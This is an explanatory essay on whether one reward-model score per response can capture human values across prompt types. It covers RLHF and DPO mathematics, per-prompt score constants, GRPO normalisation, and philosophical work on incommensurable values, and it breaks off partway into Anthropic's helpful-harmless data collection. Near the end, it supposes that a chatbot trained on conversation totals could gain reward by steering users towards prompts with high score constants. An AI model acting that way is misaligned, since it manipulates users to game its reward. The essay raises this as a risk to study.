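# Can one quality score per response represent human values across different kinds of prompts?

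## How a quality score is learned and what its numbers mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word in a large amount of text. This is not enough to make them give the responses people prefer, so developers train them further. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model gives each response to a prompt a single number as its score, and developers train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

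An ordinary reward model scores every response with the same kind of number, whether the response is a medical answer, a comic poem, a summary, a business email or a refusal of a dangerous request. But people value different qualities on different prompts. If a prompt asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, most people would prefer a dull response with the correct figure to a fresh, funny one with the wrong figure. For a comic poem about a headache, most would prefer the more inventive response even if it were less accurate. Whether one kind of number can represent what people value across all these prompts depends on what the number means, which in turn depends on how developers obtain it.

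### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a three-step procedure. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt, and the developers fitted a reward model to these comparisons, using about 33,000 training prompts. Finally, they trained the language model on a further 31,000 prompts to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. A single reward model scored responses to every kind of prompt. Of the prompts in its data that came from OpenAI's customers, 45.6% asked for some kind of writing, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for brainstorming and 4.2% asked for a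 summary.

The design has changed little. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical reward model as a language model with a final linear layer added. The language model condenses the prompt x and response y into a list of features, and the linear layer turns that list into a single number, r(x, y).

To learn from comparisons, the developers need an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

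P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of −2 gives 12%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

Loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

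Here y_w is the response the rater preferred, y_l is the other one, and E is the average over the dataset. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. This is the logistic regression loss with score differences as the input.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. Researchers call the language model under training the policy, written π, because for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over responses. The developers look for the policy that maximises

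E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

The second term is a penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π_ref, and β sets how much each bit of movement costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The problem has an exact solution:

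π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows that the score serves to make higher-scoring responses more likely relative to lower-scoring ones.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the same formula to express the score in terms of the policy that optimizes it. The score equals β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO still uses one number per response, implicit in the policy's probabilities, so everything below about the meaning of score differences also applies to it.

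### Every prompt has its own zero

Suppose someone adds a constant c(x) to the scores of all responses to one prompt, such as 10 points to every answer to the dosage question. The difference between any two of those scores stays the same, because (r1 + c) − (r2 + c) = r1 − r2, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities and the loss do not change. The trained policy does not change either, because every term in the solution and Z(x) are multiplied by the same factor, exp(c(x) / β), which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues state both results as lemmas. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so the poem scores could drop by 3 while the dosage scores rise by 10, and the scores would fit the comparison data equally well.

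A numerical example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) shows how much this leaves open. The example is a decision to keep or replace a machine's engine, at either low or high mileage. Mileage stands in for the prompt, and the decision stands in for the response. Rawat starts from known rewards, computes the optimal policy, and then recovers scores from that policy with DPO's formula.

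| Prompt (mileage) | Response | True reward | Recovered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The recovered scores preserve the gap at each mileage exactly, 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high. But they reverse the order across mileages: keeping the engine was worth far more at low mileage than at high, and the recovered scores make it worth slightly less. The calculation is correct, but the preferences never contained information about how values compare across mileages.

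In a real reward model, the constant for each prompt depends on the network's starting weights, its training data and how it generalises from other prompts. But the comparisons used in training never test these constants, which becomes a problem when a score is used by itself. If a developer blocks every response that scores below −1, that threshold could be strict for medical prompts and lax for chemistry prompts, for reasons unrelated to danger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore advises a separate calibration step before reward scores are used for safety gating. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

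The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores also causes trouble when developers combine several reward models in the hope that their errors will cancel. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that if each model's scores for a prompt include a different constant, the minimum or median of those scores is meaningless. The paper adds a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. This makes the models comparable with one another by convention, but it doesn't show how good the answers to one prompt are relative to the answers to another, because two dreadful answers and two excellent ones both end up with scores centred near zero. The InstructGPT developers used a cruder convention. They shifted all scores by the same amount so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0, which left the differences between prompts unchanged.

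Raters might be able to supply the missing information by comparing responses to different prompts, such as a dosage answer and a poem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that no theory restricts comparisons to responses to the same prompt. The paper argues that comparisons across prompts would even improve the data, since responses to different prompts tend to be further apart in score and raters judge wide gaps more consistently. This argument assumes that both responses already have a place on a common scale that raters can perceive. For a dosage answer and a poem, that assumption is in doubt, and ordinary preference data provide no evidence about it.

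### A gap in scores measures agreement

If levels mean nothing across prompts, differences at least mean something definite. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the score difference gives

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that a rater prefers y1. The right-hand side is the log-odds of preference. If 95 raters in 100 prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(95/5) = 2.94. If 60 in 100 prefer A, the best gap is log(60/40) = 0.41. An even split gives 0. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has an equivalent form that some readers may find easier, in which every response has a positive strength e^r and wins in proportion to it: at 95/5 response A is 19 times as strong as B, at 60/40 one and a half times.

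The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they had split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, that rate would correspond to a split of about 84/16 and a score gap of about 1.6. The real pairs must have varied a good deal around those values.

The gap between two scores does not measure how much is at stake. If 95 of 100 raters prefer a birthday greeting to one that misspells the recipient's name, the gap is 2.94. It is also 2.94 if 95 of 100 prefer a dosage answer to one that would put the reader in hospital. A hard question about end-of-life care also has high stakes, but if raters split 60/40 between two answers, the gap is only 0.41, less than a seventh of the gap for the greetings. Raters who only choose between two responses cannot record how much the choice matters. Importance can affect the score only indirectly, because raters may be more careful,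 and so agree more, when they notice that the stakes are high.

### Training on many kinds of prompt at once

Developers train one policy on all prompt types together, so the size of the gaps decides where it changes most. The exact solution makes this easy to calculate. Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, equally likely before training. Afterwards the policy gives the favoured one with the following probability:

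| Rater split | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 95/5 | 64% | 95% | over 99.99% |

With a strong penalty (β = 5), training changes the policy noticeably where raters agree but very little where they are divided. At β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split. With a weak penalty, the policy almost always gives the response that 60% of raters preferred, so the other 40% almost never see the one they wanted. Raters seem likely to agree more about dosage answers than about poems, though this will vary with the poems. If they do, training at a given β changes the dosage answers more.

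Reward variance, meaning the spread of scores among the responses the policy is likely to give, also affects how fast the policy improves. The gradient for a prompt, the signal that drives learning, shrinks as that spread narrows. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the lower bound ten times longer. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one with wider gaps between scores. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the link between variance and speed. In the two-response example, the 95/5 prompt has about 53 times the variance of the 60/40 prompt. The theorem about time concerns an average over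 all training prompts, so it gives no figure for poems compared with dosage questions, but the policy should improve more slowly on prompts with less variance.

One remedy is to normalise scores within each prompt. The best-known version is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes the constant c(x), and the division removes any difference in scale between prompts. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in a group of two, the better response gets +1 and the worse gets −1, however large the gap between their scores, so a 95/5 pair and a 60/40 pair carry equal weight in training. They also show that the resulting policy no longer has the exponential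 form given above.

This puts scores for poems and dosage questions on the same scale, but it discards the one thing the gap between scores measured. When all the responses in a group are almost equally good, dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes trivial differences, and any noise in the reward model, look as large as substantial differences in other groups.

Researchers have studied this side effect mostly where the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified the division as a source of bias between easy and hard questions and proposed dropping it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that an improvement on a question that the policy gets right with probability p counts with weight 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 at p = 0.5, about 3.3 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and about 10 at p = 0.01,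 so choosing to normalise means giving more weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

One compromise, recommended in *Manifold Bandits* (2026), is to rescale rewards to a shared range when their size differs across prompts, tasks or datasets, so that a program that selects training prompts does not favour some just because their rewards are larger numbers. Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) used another in *GoLongRL*, where they trained on nine types of long-document task. Each response received one score, but the measure depended on the task, such as exact match for finding a fact, a ranking measure for ordering items, or word overlap with a reference for summaries. They divided by a standard deviation computed over a whole task type instead of a single prompt, which puts the measures on a similar scale and keeps the differences between prompts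 of the same type. Together with a reweighting by difficulty, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on long-document tests from 62.2 to 63.0, a much smaller gain than the new training data produced (53.0 to 62.2).

Putting scores for different kinds of prompts on the same scale does not guarantee that each kind has equal influence on training either. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used GRPO, which normalises scores, to train models on programming, arithmetic puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, drawing prompts from each with equal probability. The squared gradients from the programming prompts were up to 15 times those from mathematics. In a second mixture, of only mathematical tasks, basic arithmetic produced squared gradients up to 33 times those of the other tasks. The tasks with the largest gradients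 were not the ones with most to learn, and programming was among those that improved least. Neither the size of the normalised scores nor the length of the responses explained the imbalance across tasks. All of these tasks had checkable answers, so the same may not hold for safety prompts and poems under a learned score, but the result is a reason not to treat the scale of the scores as the whole problem.

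### Weights that change with the prompt

A single score can give accuracy more weight in dosage answers than in poems. Suppose each response has two qualities, accuracy and originality, each rated from 0 to 1, and the score is a weighted sum of the two, with weights that depend on the prompt. If response A has accuracy 0.9 and originality 0.2, and response B has accuracy 0.4 and originality 0.9, then A can score higher on a dosage question and B can score higher on a request for a poem.

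| Prompt | Weights (accuracy, originality) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage question | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Poem | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Each response gets one number, and both rankings are correct. Any fixed set of weights would give the wrong ranking on one of the two prompts, because A beats B when accuracy has a weight above 7/12 (about 0.58) and loses when the weight is below that.

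An actual reward model can weight qualities differently for different prompts because the prompt is one of its inputs. The final layer described by Duan and colleagues applies the same weights to every prompt, but the network computes the features it weights from the prompt and response together, so those features can already reflect how much accuracy matters for that prompt. Only experiments can show whether a given reward model has learned sensible weights for dosage questions and poems.

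Different responses can get the same score. A dosage answer with accuracy 0.82 and originality 0.92 would score 0.83, the same as A in the table, though the two differ in both respects and a cautious doctor might not consider them equal. The poem's score of 0.85 also does not make it a better response than the dosage answer, which scored 0.83, because adding any constant to the poem scores would leave every preference unchanged.

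### Three kinds of collapse

A single score can lose information in three ways, which arguments about it often mix up. It can merge different qualities, as when accuracy and originality are combined into 0.83. It can merge prompt types, when one model and one training run serve both dosage questions and poems. It can also merge people, when raters with different views contribute to one score. These losses can occur separately. A reward model fitted to one person's judgements of poems merges only that person's standards of rhythm, wit and sense. Separate reward models for medicine and poetry would keep those prompt types apart but could still merge qualities and people. Prompt-dependent weights help with prompt types, but they can't accommodate two people who want different weights for the same poem, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. Rawat stresses that fitting a score to many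 people's pooled comparisons already applies a rule for combining their preferences, which in some cases resembles a voting method called the Borda count.

A quality score also depends on the instructions given to raters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the raters who supplied the training data were told to put helpfulness to the user first, while those who judged the finished models were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. When a request is potentially harmful, raters following these different instructions can rank the same two responses in opposite orders, and the resulting score doesn't show which instruction they followed.

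The word "represent" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that a score reproduces a ranking, putting A above B for the dosage question and B above A for the poem. For any one prompt, a single number per response can do this whenever the ranking is complete and has no cycles. It could also mean that the score explains the ranking, so that a reader can tell whether A won on accuracy or on style. That requires the separate qualities and their weights, which some reward models keep. Or it could mean that the score shows how opinion is distributed. The gap between two scores does this only in part, because it shows the expected split between the responses but not who prefers which or how strongly. A gap of 0.41 fits sixty raters who are sure of A and forty who are sure of B, but it also fits a hundred raters who can hardly tell the two apart and lean slightly towards A.

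## Whether values of different kinds fit on one scale

One objection to quality scores is that wit and rhythm, or safety and helpfulness, are different kinds of value, so no single number can measure both. If this is right, it applies even when one person judges responses to one prompt. That case is the simplest to examine because it involves no disagreement between raters or differences between prompts.

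### When a ranking has a score

Suppose someone ranks a finite set of responses to a prompt. Her ranking is complete if, for any two responses, she considers one better or considers them equally good. It is transitive if, whenever she considers A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she considers A at least as good as C. Any ranking with both properties can be turned into scores by giving each response one point for every response in the set that it is at least as good as. Better responses then have higher scores, and equally good ones have the same score. This works whatever her reasons for the ranking, so a single score can reflect both wit and rhythm even if the two have nothing in common.

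Some complete and transitive rankings of infinitely many options have no score. The economist Gerard Debreu proved in 1954 that, roughly, such a ranking of a continuous range of options has a continuous score if tiny changes to an option never make it jump past a clearly better or worse one. The standard example of a ranking with no score is a lexicographic one, which works like alphabetical order. Suppose someone ranks responses by safety and uses helpfulness only to break exact ties, and both can take any value between 0 and 1. Each safety level would need its own interval of scores, running from its least helpful response to its most helpful, and the intervals couldn't overlap. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are more safety levels than fractions, so no score exists.

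This exception doesn't apply to a language model's responses, because there are only finitely many texts of any maximum length. If safety and helpfulness have whole-number grades from 0 to 10, the score 11 × safety + helpfulness reproduces a strict safety-first ranking. A critic of single scores therefore has to show that the person's judgements are incomplete or cyclic. Most of the philosophical argument has been about completeness.

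### Two poems and a repaired line

Suppose a person asks a chatbot for a comic poem about a headache and gets two. Poem A has better jokes and poem B has better rhythm. After reading both several times, she thinks neither is better. Then she sees A+, which is A with one weak line repaired. A+ is clearly better than A, but she doesn't think it is better than B.

No score fits all three judgements. If A scored higher or lower than B, the score would rank two poems that she does not rank. If they had the same score, A+ would score higher than A and therefore higher than B, but she doesn't judge A+ to be better than B. So she can't regard A and B as equally good, even though she regards neither as better. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. In a well-known version, Joseph Raz compared a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist (Andersson and Hsieh 2025, *Incommensurable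 Values*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Two numbers per poem can represent differences in value that a single number cannot. The philosopher Rabinowicz leaves this possibility open when he mentions assigning vectors of numbers to items. Suppose a reader grades each poem's jokes and rhythm separately from 0 to 10, and considers any weight on jokes between 0.4 and 0.6 reasonable, with the rest on rhythm.

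| Poem | Jokes, rhythm | Score with weight 0.4 on jokes | Score with weight 0.6 on jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| A+ | 8, 5 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| B | 4, 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

A+ beats A at both weights. B beats both at 0.4 and loses to both at 0.6. If she calls a poem better only when it wins at every reasonable weight, all three of her judgements follow. A larger repair that raised A's rhythm to 6 would make A beat B at both weights, with scores of 6.8 and 7.2. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) proposes an AI agent that applies this rule using several reward models, each weighting the objectives slightly differently. The agent would treat a choice as hard when the models ranked the options differently. The proposal is conceptual, and Wang did not test it.

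A single score can still match every preference she has as long as it puts A+ above A, wherever it puts B. The same holds for any finite set of responses if her preferences contain no cycles, because one can always fill the gaps in an incomplete ranking without reversing any part of it. But the score also adds preferences she doesn't have. If A scores 5, B scores 6 and A+ scores 7, then B ranks above A and A+ ranks above B.

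This is harmless when choosing one poem to show her, even though the score describes her taste incorrectly. The top-scoring poem is no worse than any other, and one theory of justified choice, which Amartya Sen called maximisation, requires nothing more.

### Why the poems might not compare

Many writers trace such cases to value pluralism, the view associated with Isaiah Berlin that there are several fundamental values, such as liberty and equality, that no common measure can rank. *The Specification Trap* (2025) infers directly from Berlin's position that "no consistent utility function" can represent human values completely. But the existence of several values is not enough for that conclusion. Almost everyone would prefer a poem with excellent jokes and one clumsy line to a poem with perfect rhythm and no jokes, even though jokes and rhythm differ in kind as much there as they do in A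 and B. Wang makes the general point that incommensurability holds between options, not objectives. A shopper can completely rank baskets of apples and oranges even though the two fruits differ in kind. Pluralism allows for incomparable options, but examples such as A and B are needed to show that any exist.

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says that philosophers use "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas" about lacking a common measure. Some mean only that nobody can say how much better one item is than another. The counting method would still give such items a score, since it needs only their order. The poems pose a problem for it because they are incommensurable in the stronger sense that neither is better and they are not equal.

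Raz's own explanation is that some options are incomparable, and that reason permits choosing either. He also thought that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. He argued that someone who would name a price for spending a month away from their spouse does not have the kind of relationship that involves such a refusal. Elizabeth Anderson argued that if comparing two goods serves no practical purpose, there is no truth about which is better. One of her examples of a pointless comparison was ranking all works of art by their intrinsic merit. Chang replied that people sometimes do need to compare such things. Training a reward model now requires such comparisons, but a developer's need for a ranking doesn't guarantee that a true one exists.

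Chang herself thinks that items such as A and B are comparable because they are on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Applied to the poems, her argument imagines making A slightly worse, one joke at a time, until the result is plainly worse than B and so comparable with it. Losing one joke is too small a change to make incomparable poems comparable, so every earlier version, including A itself, must also be comparable with B. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, so even a single grain must be one. If Elson is right, the argument does not establish parity. Even if the poems are on a par, a single score could not represent that, because A and A+ would both be on a par with B while differing from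 each other.

John Broome explains the cases by vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are. "Better than" may have similar borderline cases, so it may be indeterminate whether A+ is better than B. The small-improvement argument works only if it is false that A+ is better than B, and *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the examples do not establish this.

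Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. Imagine improving A line by line until it is clearly better than B, and suppose that for part of the way neither is better. The end of that stretch is surely vague, so at some point it is false that B is better but indeterminate whether the improved A is. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that whenever this happens, the improved A is better. The stretch would then have a sharp end, so he concludes that the whole middle region is vague and none of it is incommensurable.

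Critics have produced many counterexamples to the principle, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) models value in a way that allows for both phenomena. *How It All Relates* rejects Broome's argument but shares his conclusion that one of the three ordinary relations holds in every hard case, even if it is sometimes indeterminate which.

Another possibility is that one poem is better, or that they are equal, and she can't tell. Wang rejects this as a general explanation, using Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the student would still find the choice hard even if he could predict the results of both options exactly. Her case seems similar, since she has every word of both poems in front of her. But she might still not know how much jokes should count against rhythm, and her failure to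 find an answer doesn't prove that there is none.

These explanations have different consequences for scoring. If she simply does not know which poem is better, a correct score exists, and a more careful reader might find it. If "better" is vague, several scores are equally acceptable, one for each reasonable way of making the word precise. If the poems are incomparable or on a par, any scores given to them imply a false comparison. The small-improvement argument alone does not show which explanation is right.

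### What forced choices record

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls alignment procedures "flawed from the start" because raters generally have to pick a winner. Forced choices can produce misleading scores. Suppose the person compares each pair of poems equally often, nearly always picks A+ over A, and picks at random when she has no preference. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit her choices are 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A.

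| Comparison | Her choices | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The fitted scores understate her one preference and add two she doesn't have. A real reward model shares its parameters across many prompts, so its errors would differ in size. Training can magnify these errors. If the three poems are equally likely at first and the penalty is β = 1, the exact solution produces A+ 56% of the time, B 29% and A 15%. At β = 0.1, it produces A+ about 99.9% of the time. She would be glad to see less of A, but it also almost never produces B, which she never thought was worse than A+.

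An even split between A and B alone would give a gap of zero, whether the poems were equal, on a par, incomparable or merely too hard for her to judge. Comparing A+ with B doesn't reliably identify equality either. An improvement should break a tie, but a repaired line is easy to notice next to A, where everything else is the same, and easy to overlook next to B. We would therefore also expect a hurried reader of two equally good poems to split evenly between A+ and B. Wang argues that choices alone can't separate these cases. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it all along, picked arbitrarily, or thought about it until a preference formed.

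Developers could let raters report that two responses are incomparable. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) treats incomparability as a separate kind of feedback from indifference, and cites the economist Robert Aumann's 1962 argument that forcing a choice on someone who can't choose violates their rationality. There is some evidence that people do have incomplete preferences, which such feedback could record. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites two empirical papers, from 2019 and 2023, that found them. Wang doubts that ordinary raters could reliably tell incommensurability from equality or uncertainty, and a small panel of trained experts would not be representative. A plain "no preference" button would not distinguish these cases, but it would keep random picks from entering the data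 as preferences.

### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning researchers have had a similar dispute about whether one number can express an agent's goals. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued more broadly in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They accepted that agents have several objectives, but said that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them.

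Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted sums can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose one poem gets 10 for jokes and 0 for rhythm, another gets 0 for jokes and 10 for rhythm, and a third gets 4.5 for both. With any weights that add up to 1, the third scores 4.5 and one of the others scores at least 5, so the balanced poem never wins, even though someone who wants both qualities might well prefer it. Other ways of computing a single score can avoid this problem. Multiplying the two grades, for example, gives the balanced poem 20.25 and the others 0.

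They also argue that an agent that keeps its objectives separate, instead of merging them, can adapt quickly when priorities change and can explain which trade-off led to a bad outcome. Another argument they make is from biology. An animal must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours, and even if the brain has something like a common currency, its exchange rates change with context. If a score's weights depend on the prompt, they also change with context, so the biological argument counts mainly against fixed weights.

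Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They define a goal as a preference relation over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over probability distributions of histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent such a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

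- **Completeness:** of any two distributions, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is preferred.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
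- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The fifth matters little when a reward model scores a whole response once, at the end. Completeness allows someone to be indifferent between two options, such as an apple and a banana, but Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference at all, and cite Chang's discussion of justice and mercy.

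Independence and continuity matter because training raises a policy's average score over all the responses it might give. With the safety-first formula above, a perfectly safe and helpful response scores 120, a safe but useless one 110, and a dangerous and useless one 0. A policy that gives the perfect response 95% of the time and the dangerous one 5% of the time averages 114, so it beats a policy that is always safe and useless. Someone who puts safety strictly first would prefer the second policy. Giving safety more points wouldn't fix this, because the risky policy would still win if its chance of a dangerous response were small enough. A person who rejects even the smallest such chance has preferences that violate continuity. Vamplew and colleagues say a scalar can't represent a lexicographic ordering, and they are right about risky policies, though a scalar can represent such an ordering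 over a finite list of responses. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) offers an axiomatic framework for lexicographic goals instead.

A limit on average harm can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy that gives harmful responses at most 1% of the time. Policy X has helpfulness 5 and is never harmful, while Y has helpfulness 10 and is harmful 2% of the time, so the developer prefers X. Now suppose both policies refuse half the time, and that a refusal is harmless but has zero helpfulness. X's helpfulness falls to 2.5. Y's falls to 5, but Y is now harmful only 1% of the time, so it meets the limit and the developer prefers it. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and exclude such goals from their account of goals and purposes. A developer who finds the limit sensible could instead reject the axiom.

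The answer also depends on what counts as a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that the hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just one fixed way of behaving, since a reward of +1 for each matching action and −1 for any other is enough to express that goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes more recent extensions that let a numerical signal express goals such as keeping a running total within a given range. These extensions do not, however, supply a preference where a person has none. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) accepts the analysis by Bowling and colleagues and warns that writing down a reward function already rules out incomparability.

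*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) goes further and argues that completeness fails for evolved agents, whose basic goal is only to persist. It says this "good enough" standard allows no complete ranking of outcomes. That part of the argument seems mistaken, because sorting outcomes into good enough and not good enough is a complete ranking with two levels, which the scores 1 and 0 represent.

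Some philosophers defend completeness as a requirement of rationality. Johan Gustafsson does so with a type of argument called a money pump. Suppose the person has A+. She has no objection to swapping it for B, or to swapping B for A, so she can end up with a worse poem than she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, who reply that she can protect herself by refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then keep B when offered A, because A is worse than A+. The reply seems to work, but it requires her to remember what she turned down, which someone with a complete ranking would not need to do.

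### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Even a complete ranking leaves out why someone prefers one response to another. For this reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept, whereas humour, beauty and health are "thick" concepts, which describe a thing as well as evaluating it. On their account, people construct preferences from judgements that use thick concepts. They propose modelling this in three stages: evaluate the options on each value, weigh the values against one another where possible, and then decide. Where the values can't be weighed against one another, the model leaves some options unranked relative to each other.

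The reasons for a preference matter when a reward model has to score something new. Suppose two people prefer poem A to poem B, one because she likes A's jokes and the other because B mentions a brand of painkiller he dislikes. They agree about these two poems but may disagree about a third that has A's jokes and mentions the brand. More comparisons could reveal the difference if some include poems on which the two reasons would lead to different choices.

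Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider single scores reasonable in narrow settings where people are willing to trade values off, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. They also observe that raters in RLHF usually judge something specific, such as how well a response follows instructions. In line with this view, Abel and colleagues quote Chang's remark that a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. A prompt often specifies the respect. For example, it is easier to say whether a text is a good comic poem than whether it is good, although knowing that the task was a comic poem did not settle the choice between A and B.

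Scores that span many contexts are a greater concern because a system that adds up context-dependent rewards over time has an incentive to steer people towards contexts where high rewards are easy to get. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores could create the same incentive by accident. If developers train a chatbot on the total score for a conversation, the constants no longer cancel, because an early response affects what the user asks next. The chatbot can then gain by leading users towards prompts that happen to have high constants.

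Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that, instead of matching preferences, AI systems follow norms suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these norms. Wang objects that such norms can also produce hard choices. For instance, an assistant's role might include both candour and kindness, which could conflict when a user shares a bad poem. Wang adds that preference data are abundant, and that the alternatives tend to rely more on experts and so are less democratic.

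A user who faces a hard choice may still find it easy to rank responses about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. She may be unable to rank the countries, even as equals, and then no pair of scores would represent her view. But if she asks a chatbot for advice, it could recommend one country, or it could explain what she would give up in each case and leave the decision to her. She might firmly prefer the explanation, so she could rank the two responses without ranking the countries. This does not help with the poems, because there the responses are themselves the things the user has to value.

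## Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the two qualities that chatbot developers have most often tried to combine in one score. They don't conflict on most prompts. A good recipe, for example, is both helpful and harmless. But if someone asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi network, the most helpful response is also the most harmful. A reward model with a single score therefore has to learn which quality matters for which prompt.

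### Two sets of instructions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, collected comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one kind of conversation, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with writing, questions or plans. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In the other kind, they tried to provoke harmful responses, a practice called red-teaming, and chose the more harmful of the two. Anthropic treated the other response as the better one. The developers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

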